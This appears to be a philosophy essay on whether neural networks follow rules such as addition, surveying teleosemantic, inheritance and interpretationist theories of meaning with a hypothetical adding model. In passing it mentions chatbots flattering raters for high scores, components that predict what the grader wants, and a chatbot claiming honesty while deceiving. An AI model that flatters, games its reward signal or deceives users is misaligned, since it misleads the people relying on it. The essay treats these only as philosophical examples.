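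Gradient descent seems to qualify as a form of selection. If part of the adding model carries 1s into the next column, it is there because earlier versions of it made the right digits more probable and the optimiser strengthened them. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise treat training as selection through learning in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Engineers may also use the more familiar kind of selection by training several networks from different seeds and keeping the best.

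Training doesn't select everything in a network, however. Suppose the adding model has a separate list of numbers for each position in its context window. No sum in its record takes more than 63 tokens, so the lists for positions 64 to 100 never affected the loss and, on this account, have no function. Unless the optimiser routinely shrinks all weights, those lists still have their random starting values. A sum of two 30-digit numbers can take 93 tokens, and the random values may well make the model get it wrong. The model would then fail at its purpose, if its purpose extends that far, even though every part that training shaped is working normally, much as a hoverfly can miss a female because of the wind.

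### Prediction and feedback

Chatbots have a more complicated history, because they learn first from predicting text and then from feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* shows why the difference matters with an example in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" has made a mistake if its task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to predict what people write.

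Pretraining reinforces likely continuations whether or not they are true, so it gives the model the task of prediction. But human raters mark answers down for being false. After training on their ratings, the model still tends to give the answers it does partly because they are true, which can make truth part of its task. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares such changes to the history of Play-Doh, which was a wallpaper cleaner until its maker began to sell it as a toy and improve it for that use.

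Coelho Mollo and Millière agree about feedback, and argue more tentatively that prediction can sometimes be enough. They call predicting the next token a model's *proximate* function, and call the broader things it achieves by doing so its *ultimate* functions. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. In the Othello model, the internal states that track the board helped it predict legal moves, so tracking the board became their function. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this mainly in limited domains such as games.

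*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) is more doubtful that pretraining gives models any function that concerns the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, from a 2026 conference, extends the doubt to feedback, arguing that pretrained models represent which words occur together and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. If all the raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reinforce "Sydney". One reply is that raters are usually right, so the truth still explains most of their ratings, but this makes the model's function depend on how reliable its raters were.

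The adding model learned only from prediction. If its record had contained the misprint "48+7=56", answering 56 would have lowered the loss and counted as a correct prediction. The record contains no misprints, so predicting the next token and adding require the same outputs on those 50,000 sums. We can use Coelho Mollo and Millière's distinction to say that the model predicts by adding, and that adding is therefore its ultimate function, but not to determine whether that function covers 21-digit numbers.

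### A finite history and the quoverfly

Training reinforced "add" and "add numbers of up to 20 digits, and otherwise print 5" equally. Teleosemantics might still distinguish the two rules, because it selects the rule that explains the model's success rather than the one the network now computes.

Millikan considers a similar problem for the fly. Suppose no female's image ever moved at between 500° and 510° per second as she approached a male. The "quoverfly" rule is to follow the formula at all other speeds and do nothing at these, so it would fit every successful chase in history. But Millikan denies that following it is one of the fly's purposes, because the exception doesn't help explain why those chases succeeded. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm because of its lining, not its colour.

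We can treat the adding model the same way. The clause about printing 5 had no effect during training, so we can drop it from the explanation, which leaves addition. If this is right, the output 1 for our 21-digit sum is a mistake, even if every undamaged copy of the network produces it. We could not have concluded this from the model's dispositions or its circuits.

Millikan admits to assuming that the quoverfly rule is the ordinary rule with something added. Someone who took the quoverfly rule as basic would say that the ordinary rule is the one with something added. The assumption depends on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones such as "grue". Millikan regards this distinction as common sense and doesn't try to defend it. The assumption is easy to accept for the fly, because the formula works due to the geometry of motion, which doesn't change at 500° per second.

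It is less clear what corresponds to geometry for the adding model. An output succeeded in training if it matched the record, which a program had generated. Suppose one such program adds numbers of any length and another adds only the last twenty digits of each number. If engineers ask both for the same 50,000 sums and get identical records, the same learning procedure then produces identical weights. If the explanation of a model's success includes the program that generated its record, one of these models is for adding and the other is for adding the last twenty digits. If the explanation includes only the record, it contains nothing about numbers with more than twenty digits.

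Leaving out idle clauses is also less effective against the rule about the last twenty digits. "Add the first twenty columns from the right" describes what was needed in every training sum, so a critic could say that "and add any further columns too" is the idle part. Millikan could reply that carrying works in the twentieth column for the same reason as in the third, so the number 20 plays no part in the explanation. This is a good reply if the network handles every column with the same component. If it has learned twenty separate components, one for each column, each has its own history of success and none has dealt with a twenty-first column. So what training selected may depend both on the training record and on how the network works.

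### Flies and small dark things

More than one description can fit even the selection history. Frogs snap at flies and at other small, dark, moving things. Most of the small dark things around their ancestors were flies, so the things their ancestors survived by catching fit both descriptions. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its purpose is to catch flies, but not if its purpose is to catch small dark things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Jerry Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate in this way.

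Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about the answer. Shea says the frog's task is to catch flies, or nutritious objects, because catching them kept the disposition going. Karen Neander holds that a toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects, and Goldstein and Levinstein use this as their example of how selection fixes content. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* looks at how the receiver of a signal responds. Some monkeys run into the trees when they hear a certain call, so the call is true when running into the trees would help them survive, which is when a leopard is near. Millikan also favours the more distant object. A male hoverfly that chases a pebble conforms to the turning formula but fails to catch a female, and only catching females produced descendants.

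Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about determinacy are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable for frogs, since a biologist can explain the snapping without choosing between the descriptions. It doesn't help with the adding model, because we want to know whether the output 1 is a mistake, and the answer depends on which description we choose.

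For a chatbot, the corresponding descriptions are "be helpful" and "get a high score". Millikan's treatment of the pebble seems to favour "be helpful", since that is the more distant goal. But in training, the score plays the part of reproduction. No hoverfly ever left descendants by chasing a pebble, whereas a useless, flattering answer that gets a high score does strengthen the weights that produced it.

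Parts of the chatbot can be for something other than getting a high score, even if training kept them because they raised the score. A hoverfly's wings spread because they helped hoverflies reproduce, but we say the wings are for flying, because flying is how they helped. By the same reasoning, a component that raised the score by recalling facts is for recalling facts, and one that raised it by flattering raters is for flattery. A component might also have raised the score by predicting what the grader wanted, as the experiments on reward-seeking suggest can happen. One training history can produce all three kinds of component, which gives us several standards for the parts and no obvious way to choose one for the whole model.

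The function may not match any of our descriptions exactly. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because its history of selection is so unlike ours. Perhaps the chatbot tracks some mixture of being useful and sounding confident that we have no word for.

### Swampman and identical weights

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, turning a dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" would talk and do sums as Davidson did. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so teleosemantics seems to imply that he means nothing by "plus". *Making AI Intelligible* calls this arguably a bad result. Such duplicates of people don't exist, but a network's weights are numbers in a file, and identical files can have different histories.

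The most common case is copying. A copy of the adding model exists because the original did well enough for someone to keep it, just as a young hoverfly has its mechanism because of what its ancestors did. The copy therefore has the same function, although nobody trained it. This conclusion requires few concessions, and teleosemantics needs it because nearly all the chatbots people use are copies.

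Distillation is a harder case. Engineers train a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The weights normally differ, but suppose they come out identical and both models give 1 for our 21-digit sum. If the teacher's function is to add, its output is a mistake. The same output from the same weights is correct in the student, because the student's function was to match the teacher.

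We can soften this result by giving the student two functions, matching the teacher and thereby adding, much as the fly turns by the formula and thereby catches females. The student's output then succeeds at matching but fails at adding. However, we then have to decide how far back the student's history goes, because adding is one of its functions only if that history includes the teacher's training rather than starting with the distillation.

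Finally, a random number generator might happen to produce the adding model's weights. With 63 million weights of 16 bits each, the chance is 1 in 2¹'⁰⁰⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, so this will never happen, but the case tests Millikan's view that functions always come from history. On that view, the random copy follows no rule and can't make mistakes. That is much easier to accept for the copy than for Swampman, who would insist that he means addition. But it also means that nobody could tell whether a model follows a rule by examining its file or outputs. The same circuits explain the output 55 for 48 + 7 equally well in the trained model and the copy, so saying that the trained model follows a rule adds nothing to that explanation.

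*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's theory as a response to Swampman because it relaxes the demand for an evolutionary history. Swampman could gradually acquire functions by learning from his successes. The random model can't learn if its weights are fixed, but people might keep it because it adds well, and its adding would then contribute to its survival. In that case, it would start to follow a rule because people kept it, even though its weights and outputs hadn't changed.

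A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, argues that Swampman has meaningful thoughts from the start because those thoughts are well explained as optimised to match the world, just as a chess grandmaster's moves are well explained by the desire to win. This avoids the strange verdict that Swampman's thoughts mean nothing, but it makes meaning depend on which explanation fits best rather than on the actual history. We would then need a standard for judging which explanation is best.

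*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to replace training history with *deployment functions*. An AI system has the function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it for that. Its components get their functions from what they contribute, even if nobody knows about them. For example, minerals in Roman concrete formed structures that made it last in seawater. Forming those structures was the minerals' function, even though no Roman could have conceived of them. On this proposal, the copy, the student and the random model would all have the function of adding as soon as someone used them to add. If the user wanted sums of any length, the output 1 would be a mistake in all three.

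This fits how engineers talk about failures, since they usually care about a model's present task. But the same file would follow a different rule for a user who wanted only the last twenty digits added. The proposal also relies on people's intentions, and the sceptic can ask what makes a user's intention an intention to add rather than to quadd. Millikan answers that evolution and schooling settle what people intend. When asked how we know the result is plus and not quus, Millikan replies that if we all meant quus, then "plus" would mean quus, and "we all mean plus" would still be the right way to say so. That sentence would be true in either case, so its truth can't show that evolution and schooling have excluded quus.

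## Inheritance: meaning taken over from human text

A language model learns the word "plus" from text by people who already used it for addition, much as a child learns it from parents and teachers. On the inheritance view, the word keeps its meaning when the model prints it. So if the model prints "68 plus 57 is 5", the sentence is false for the same reason it would be false in a pupil's exercise book, whatever the model's dispositions, circuits or history of rewards.

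### Chains of use

Philosophers first worked out this kind of view for names. A speaker can use a name to refer to someone even if everything she believes about him is false. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, imagines Martha, who has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. When Martha repeats this, she is still talking about Obama, though it is her only belief about him. The example shows what is wrong with an older theory, on which a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it.

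Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) explains how this is possible. Someone first gives the name to a person, for instance by pointing at a baby. The name then passes from speaker to speaker in a chain, and Martha is at the end of a chain that began with Obama's parents. Kripke adds that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

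In the 1970s, Putnam made a similar point about general words. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms, because he relied on people who could tell the difference. Philosophers call this reliance *deference*. They call a theory *externalist* if it makes meaning depend partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

"Plus" seems to fit this pattern. Few people could define addition exactly, and many get long sums wrong. If they defer to others about the word, they mean by it what their community means. So when Smith forgets to carry and says that 19 plus 19 is 28, she says something false about addition.

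### Whether training preserves reference

Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and therefore no intentions. Kripke's condition would then seem to exclude them from every chain of communication. Koch replies that people mostly use names automatically, without intending each time to match anyone else's use, so it is enough that they don't intend to depart from it. They have to do something to secure continuity with earlier uses only when they first learn a name. According to Koch, a model's design secures this continuity, because engineers build the model to go on using words as its training texts use them, and it can't decide to use a name for something else. Koch concludes that names in a model's output refer to the same people as in the training text, and extends the argument to words such as "water", "gold" and "money".

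In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green (2025) objects to Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models build statistical representations of how words are distributed, which doesn't seem to be how people learn a language. And a model without senses can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that a model can continue the same practice by a different mechanism. This seems right, since the causal theory was meant to cover speakers who couldn't recognise the person they were naming.

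Green prefers a different argument, based on what J. L. Austin called a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as words of a certain language with its grammar. Someone can do this without understanding the words. A person who says "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, has still produced a Swahili sentence that means that the dog barks. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of that sentence contains no words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words are real words with their usual meanings. The argument also covers words that don't name anything, such as "all", "not" and arguably "plus", which Koch leaves out.

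Koch answers that a phatic act requires an intention to speak the language, because a cough that sounds like "go" isn't the word "go". Sensitivity to grammar also seems too weak to connect a name to its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have it, Koch hasn't referred to that person. Green could reply that a model's words, unlike the cough and the made-up name, come from the speech of people who used them. But then the history of the words explains their meaning, and the two accounts no longer differ much.

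In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler denies that training creates a chain, because it uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. A researcher could likewise count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books argue. Wheeler holds that a model's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to produce true and relevant ones. A thermostat's display of "70.3 F" can be true in the same way, although the thermostat intends nothing.

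Wheeler's description of training relies partly on ChatGPT's account of itself. Its main facts are correct, but they don't show that there is no chain. Counting how often a book uses the word "and" discards what the book says about its subject, whereas a model has to retain a great deal about Obama to predict text about him well. Wheeler also agrees that the human origin of the posts matters, and thinks that an accidental duplicate of a model would state no truths.

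The designers of a chatbot have probably never thought about what "plus" should mean in its outputs. They want it to produce true English sentences, and the English meaning of "plus" determines which sentences about sums are true. So Wheeler's approach also relies on the word's public meaning.

### Training as a way of fixing reference

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that externalist theories are too closely tied to human ways of communicating. In a system that has no intentions and never points at anything, something else could play the same role. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network trained to assess loan applicants using past cases that a programmer has labelled "high risk" or "low risk". They suggest that its outputs are about high risk because training scored them against that property. Looking inside the network for this meaning would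 be like examining a banknote's threads to find out why it is valuable.

They recognise that this leaves several properties that the outputs could be about. Suppose the programmer mislabels three safe borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. Every borrower labelled high risk then has the property of being either high risk or one of A, B and C. SmartCredit's outputs are about this odd property if their meaning depends on what the labelled cases actually have in common, but about high risk if it depends on what the programmer meant by the labels.

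The choice of scoring method may also matter. If a case is in fact high risk and SmartCredit gives that a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under the Brier score and by 50 per cent under log loss. A theory that ties meaning to the simplest property with a good score can therefore give different results under the two methods. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing whichever of these theories would give us, the interpreters, the most knowledge.

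The problem arises for the adding model even without mislabelled cases, because its correct sums also fit every deviant rule. The engineers' intentions could determine which of these rules the model follows, but then the model would still inherit its meaning from the engineers.

Gareth Evans distinguished the *producers* of a naming practice, who know the name's bearer and pass on information about them, from its *consumers*, who merely pick up the name and can use it only because others keep the practice going. Language models would be consumers in this sense. Millikan likewise holds that a public word has a function because earlier uses of it served speakers and hearers, and that new copies of the word inherit that function. These are accounts of public language rather than of thought. If such accounts are correct, a model's words can be meaningful even if nothing inside the model has content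 of its own.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this conclusion. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind it.
2. Language models don't have intentions of those kinds.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge her statement false, so her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about.

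They then extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages would give them different meanings. A speaker's intentions connect an utterance to the conventions of one actual language. These intentions can be implicit, so Sita doesn't have to think about conventions as long as her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat".

The second premise relies on how models work. A model's tokens often aren't units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same code whether it means the animal or the club. The same architecture can learn from protein data instead of language. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, whether or not the model has any information about what they stand for.

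This evidence is weaker than it looks. "Bat" enters the network with the same code every time, but the layers of a transformer then change its representation according to the surrounding text, so it can end up with different representations in sentences about caves and baseball. The architecture's flexibility also doesn't show what a particular trained model represents, as the Othello experiments illustrate. If an implicit intention is just an internal representation that corresponds to a word's meaning and explains its use, researchers could look for one in a model, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye haven't shown that the search would fail.

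The first premise conflicts with the inheritance view. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend a version of that view with the example of Lucy, who first hears of Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she is talking about Peano, and what she says is false because Gödel proved it. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a word can keep its meaning simply because the speaker acquired it from a community that uses it.

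Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy got both a word and a concept of Peano from the website, and that the concept explains her later use of the name. They argue that she defers through this concept, and that without some intention to defer, the name would have a new reference or none. They add that causal contact alone isn't representation, since most effects don't represent their causes.

They also argue that deferring to a community doesn't settle which of a word's uses applies. The plus sign, for example, means addition in arithmetic, but in many programming languages it also joins pieces of text, so that "68" + "57" gives "6857". A chatbot has inherited both uses, and the context usually shows which one is relevant, as when the numbers are prices on a bill. Green accepts that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter, but a few ambiguous outputs don't make all of them meaningless.

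If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people who read a chatbot's answer give it an *ersatz meaning* by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. They compare this to reading an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. "68 plus 57 is 5" would then be false only on our reading of it. Inheritance theorists think it matters that the chatbot's sentence depends on an enormous amount of English text, while the ant would have left the same trail if English had never existed.

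### Copies and new words

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model's output to a photocopy. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson's text means, although the photocopier intends nothing. A chatbot mostly produces new sentences, but they argue that its training makes it causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible, so meaning can still carry over.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye test this claim with an imaginary language, English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* speakers had written the training text, with all the same statistics, training would plausibly have produced the same weights and outputs. So the model's outputs don't seem to be sensitive to meaning.

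This is a good objection to the claim about causal sensitivity, but inheritance doesn't need that claim. If Martha had heard about a different man named Barack Obama, her brain could have been in exactly the same state, but she would have been talking about that man instead. Externalists expect that meaning can vary without any difference inside the speaker.

Names that a model coins are harder to explain, because no earlier text gives them a reference. A photocopier never produces such names. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be a serious problem for the view that models only copy meaning from human text, and consider whether it is a reason to think that models have intentions. Koch suggests that a model could introduce a name by giving a description, which people could then use to identify the thing named.

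A new sign for a rule can also get its meaning from inherited words. Suppose a chatbot introduces the sign § and explains that a § b is twice the sum of a and b. The words in the explanation have inherited meanings, so 68 § 57 is 250. But suppose the chatbot gives only two examples, 2 § 3 = 10 and 4 § 1 = 10. These fit "double the sum", "always answer 10" and infinitely many other rules. Nobody has used the sign this way before, so there is no meaning to inherit, and the sceptic's question is again about the model itself.

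### A model that quadds and says "plus"

Suppose a chatbot has learned from ordinary human text but, because of a quirk of its training, answers addition questions using quus. It prints "40 plus 16 is 56" and "68 plus 57 is 5". Engineers find a circuit that checks whether either number is 57 or more and, if so, outputs 5.

If the chatbot has inherited the word "plus", its second sentence is false, however consistently it gives this answer and however cleanly the circuit works. Provided that people mean addition by "plus", inheritance excludes quus, the rule about the last twenty digits, and ⊞ as meanings of the chatbot's word, which neither its dispositions nor its mechanism could do.

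But this doesn't show that the chatbot follows addition. Suppose a filter replaces "plus" with "quus" before the answer appears. The user now reads "68 quus 57 is 5", which is true by Kripke's definition of "quus". The filter makes the sentence true without changing the network's calculation or whatever guides it.

A thermometer with the wrong label is similar. Suppose someone has printed "°F" on a working Celsius thermometer. In a comfortable room it shows 20, and the reading is false because of what "°F" means. This doesn't imply that the mercury rose less than it should have.

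The meaning of a word and the rule a system follows are therefore different standards. The first determines whether a sentence containing the word is true, and the second determines whether the system's output is a mistake by its own standard. In people, the two usually agree because people defer to others about what words mean. Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. When a doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, the patient accepts that he was wrong and doesn't insist that he was using the word in his own way. Burge concluded that even the patient's original belief was about arthritis. By the same reasoning, if Smith wants to do what other people call adding, addition is her rule, and 28 is a mistake by her own standard.

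The quadding chatbot might defer in this fuller sense. If it did, answering 5 would be a mistake by its own standard as well as false. But Koch's argument was meant to work even for a system with no intentions, and intentions are what connect a person's own standard to the public word. So the easier it is for a model to inherit a word, the less we can infer from that inheritance about the rule it follows. Likewise, a chatbot that prints "I am being honest" may be using "honest" with its ordinary meaning. If so, the sentence is false when the chatbot is deceiving us, but its use of the word gives us no reason to think that honesty guides it.

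The gap is even wider for the adding model, because it prints only digits and the user types the plus sign. When it outputs 1 for 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 + 1, it answers the user's question wrongly because the user meant addition. The answer would be just as wrong if the user had got the 1 by rolling a die.

### Where the chain begins

Inheritance explains what a model means by what people mean, so we still need to know what makes people's "plus" mean addition. On the causal theory, a word like "water" gets its meaning when someone picks out samples of a liquid, and it then applies to whatever is the same kind of liquid. The samples are mostly H₂O, which settles whether a new liquid counts as water even if nobody knows any chemistry.

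"Plus" is much harder to introduce this way, because any sample of sums also fits some quus-like function. The phrase "the same operation as in these sums" picks out addition only if something already makes addition the operation the sums share, and the causal theory doesn't explain what that is.

Kripke's sceptic can also question the links of the chain. People join the chain by intending to use a word as others do, and something has to make this an intention to use it in the *same* way, even in cases nobody has considered. Koch's version requires no intention at the link between the training text and the model, so it avoids the difficulty there, but not at the earlier links between people.

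So the word "plus" in a chatbot's output is exactly as determinate as it is in human use. If human use excludes a deviant rule, the chatbot's word inherits that exclusion. If human use leaves open what "plus" means for numbers too large for anyone to take in, the chatbot's word is indeterminate there too, even if engineers give the chatbot enough memory to process such numbers.

Human use can also change. Green points out that "beg the question" once meant only "assume something that is up for debate", but so many speakers used it to mean "raise the question" that it now means that too. A single quadding chatbot couldn't change the meaning of "plus" this way, any more than Smith could. But if most chatbots gave 5 for 68 plus 57 and people came to accept it, "plus" might eventually mean quus, and 5 would then be the true answer.

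## Interpretation: the best account of the model

When Smith says that 19 plus 19 is 28, we can interpret her as adding badly or as following a no-carry rule perfectly. We usually choose whichever account makes better sense of everything else she says and does. *Interpretationism* is a theory of meaning based on this habit. It holds that what a system means and believes, including the rule it follows, is whatever the best overall interpretation attributes to it. The theory applies to people as well as models, so unlike inheritance, it doesn't presuppose human meaning.

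### Davidson's evidence and Lewis's

In 1973, Donald Davidson described *radical interpretation*, the task of working out what someone means from scratch, without a shared language or a translator. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) gives Davidson's two requirements for a successful theory. It must show how the meanings of sentences depend on their parts, and the interpreter must be able to check it against evidence she has, such as the objects and events that make the speaker's statements true.

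The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1974 with another version of the task. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing yet about his beliefs, desires or meanings, and asks us to "solve for the rest". Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the important difference is that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence.

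Davidson's interpreter can type sums into the adding model and read its answers. Lewis's interpreter can also inspect the model's weights and trace its circuits. If two networks give the same output for every input but have different circuits, Davidson's interpreter has to treat them alike, whereas Lewis's might conclude that they follow different rules. Lewis admitted that his interpreter's task was not a real-life one, since nobody knows enough about another person's brain. Chalmers points out that the task is much more realistic for AI systems, because engineers can know their weights, activations and history almost completely. Goldstein and Levinstein use both kinds of evidence, internal representations and dispositions to act, when they ask whether chatbots have beliefs and desires.

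### Charity

An interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings at the same time. If Karl says "It's raining" on a dry day, he may have a false belief about the weather, or he may mean something else by "raining". Davidson's answer is the *principle of charity*, by which we prefer interpretations on which the speaker mostly believes truths and reasons sensibly. Someone who answers 55 to "48 + 7" believes a truth if "+" means addition and an obvious falsehood if it means multiplication, so charity excludes multiplication.

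Choosing the interpretation that makes a speaker's answers true doesn't exclude quus, because every answer Kripke's speaker has given is true whether "plus" means addition or quus. Including the answers the speaker would give excludes quus, but not a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for the speaker to add.

Charity can even favour a deviant rule. Smith says many false things if she means addition, but none if she means the no-carry function. The same problem arises for an adding model that uses only the last twenty digits of each number. A follower of Davidson can reply that charity requires us to attribute errors where they are easy to understand, not simply to count truths. Given how Smith counts marbles, the best account of her as a whole is that she means addition but makes mistakes.

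That reply is less useful for the adding model, which does little except add. In *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, Queloz adapts Andy Clark's example of a robot that can only say "The cat is on the mat" when it sees a cat on a mat. Unless the robot shows signs of related thoughts, such as that the mat is on the cat, it isn't clear that it is thinking about cats and mats. The adding model can at least recombine its numbers, but it can't count marbles or subtract. Some interpretationists may conclude that its behavior is too limited to interpret.

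### Worse by a disjunction

Lewis added another constraint in 1983. Some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that share them are more truly alike. Having a certain electric charge is perfectly natural, being green is less natural, and being grue even less. Roughly, the shorter a property's definition in terms of the fundamental properties of physics, the more natural it is. When several interpretations fit what a speaker does, Lewis prefers the one that assigns more natural meanings, which he calls more *eligible*.

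*Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Lewis's application of this idea to Kripke. Someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas someone who quadds starts doing something different. Nothing in the speaker amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so the speaker intends to add. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction" because its definition joins two cases with "or", though it isn't hopelessly unnatural.

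On Lewis's proposal, naturalness is part of what makes it true that someone means addition, so the proposal avoids Kripke's objection that simplicity doesn't explain what the fact about meaning is. The proposal also offers a reply to people who grew up with ⊞ and find addition the more complicated rule, because if naturalness is objective, one of the two functions is more eligible regardless of which signs people learned first. Naturalness also excludes rules that no disposition could exclude, such as those that differ from addition only where the sum is too long for the adding model's window.

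Scholars disagree about how large a role Lewis intended naturalness to play. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* points out that the idea entered his philosophy only in 1983, and argues against the usual reading of its role. Others, replying to Wolfgang Schwarz, think naturalness fills a gap, because Lewis had explained how whole sentences get their truth conditions but not how single words refer. We can assess the proposal about quus without settling this disagreement.

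Boghossian objects that the proposal may not apply to mathematics. He sees "no obvious notion of naturalness" that covers both the properties in laws of nature and functions on numbers. It is hard to say how long a definition of addition in terms of charge and mass would be. One possible reply is that addition appears in the laws of nature. A 68-gram weight and a 57-gram weight together weigh 125 grams, and a physics with quaddition in place of addition would need an exception at 57. But this only helps with functions that appear in physics. It gives us no way to compare two rules for alphabetizing words, although we can mean one and not the other.

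### Ordinary regularity

James Shaw tries to keep Lewis's answer without the theory of natural properties. He and three critics discuss what he calls the "naive reply" in *Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025). The reply starts from all the sums that someone has clearly got right, up to 56 + 56 = 112. We could continue this list with 57 + 56 = 113 and 57 + 57 = 114, or with 5 as the answer to both. The first continuation is more regular, and Shaw holds that this is part of why the person means addition.

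"Regular" has its everyday sense here. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Wittgenstein on Rules*, Shaw thinks a schoolchild can understand this notion and that no scientific or metaphysical discovery could overturn it. On Lewis's theory, by contrast, if physicists found that some grue-like property was fundamental, "green" might turn out to have meant something unexpected all along. Shaw objects that nobody would change their view of what people mean because of such a discovery. The everyday notion also applies easily to numbers, which removes most of Boghossian's worry.

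Ginsborg describes how the sceptic might respond. Perhaps I intended to go on in the most "quuniform" way, which is uniform below 57 and requires 5 after that, rather than in the most uniform way. Shaw answers that regularity is part of what makes someone mean what they do, and isn't supposed to convince someone who doubts what they meant. The sceptic also lets us use our present words, including "regular", in their ordinary senses. Ginsborg isn't satisfied, because she thinks the sceptical problem is about justification from the start.

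Another critic, Oskari Kuusela, argues that what counts as the same depends on the rule. Wittgenstein's pupil did go on in the same way after 1000, relative to the rule he had picked up. Shaw holds that some patterns are more regular than others whether or not anyone follows a rule. The tides, for example, would have been regular even if there had never been any people.

Olivia Sultanescu's review accepts the point about the tides but finds a gap in the argument. Even if some mathematical functions are more regular than others, we still need to know how anyone's marks or sounds come to be about a function. This is a serious problem for the adding model, whose table pairs strings. If we read each digit as its difference from 9, the two-digit outputs fit a rule that always adds an extra 1. That rule is just as uniform as the ordinary one, so we can't use regularity to determine which numbers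 the digits stand for.

Shaw's account also needs a way to identify the clearly good applications. Suppose the model gives correct sums up to 20 digits and answers 1 to our 21-digit sum. If only the shorter sums count as clearly good, addition is their most regular continuation and the 1 is a mistake, but if all the outputs count, they fit the rule about the last twenty digits. For people, Shaw can appeal to ordinary signs that someone is calculating in good circumstances. The model shows no such signs, so we would have to rely on which answers its users accept.

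### What one should say, and how one knows it

Carla Merino-Rajme argued in 2015 that Lewis's proposal can't meet Kripke's normativity condition even if it picks out the right function. Addition is more natural than quaddition, but that is a fact about the two functions, and it doesn't seem to give me any reason to answer 125. If I wanted to quadd, the naturalness of addition would be irrelevant.

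Lewis could reply that naturalness helps to settle what I intend, and that my intention sets the standard for my answer. Shaw goes further and questions the word "ought". If the sceptic is asking what I ought to say all things considered, the answer might be "42", as a joke, or nothing, because I should be washing the dishes. If the sceptic is asking what I ought to say to give the value of "68 + 57" as I meant it, then "ought" adds nothing, and we can just ask what that value is. For the adding model we need only a standard of correctness, and both replies can provide one if the rest of the theory works.

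The objection about knowledge is harder to answer when the speaker is a person. I know straight away that 125 fits what I mean by "+", without working it out from my past sums and a theory of natural properties. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* adds that other people normally accept what I say about my own meaning, whereas nobody has such authority about naturalness. Miller, arguing against Shaw, repeats an objection to treating meaning as a basic fact, which is that it is puzzling how I can know at once what I mean when my meaning depends partly on what I do later.

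Shaw agrees that regularity doesn't solve this, and suggests a different answer. A Spanish speaker means water by "agua" partly because of causal links between her use of the word and water. She doesn't have to investigate those links to know what she means, because the same links make her belief about "agua" a belief about water. Similarly, the dispositions that make someone mean addition by "+" could also help determine what they say when they tell us what they mean. This seems plausible, though Shaw calls it only a sketch. Interpretationism is easier to defend in this respect for the adding model than for us, because the model has no views about its own meaning that need explaining.

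### From weights to beliefs

Chalmers proposes a research programme that would put Lewis's task into practice. *Propositional interpretability* explains a system in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. Researchers often find which concepts are active in a network, but that isn't enough to identify its attitudes. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the proposition is a goal, a prediction or only a supposition.

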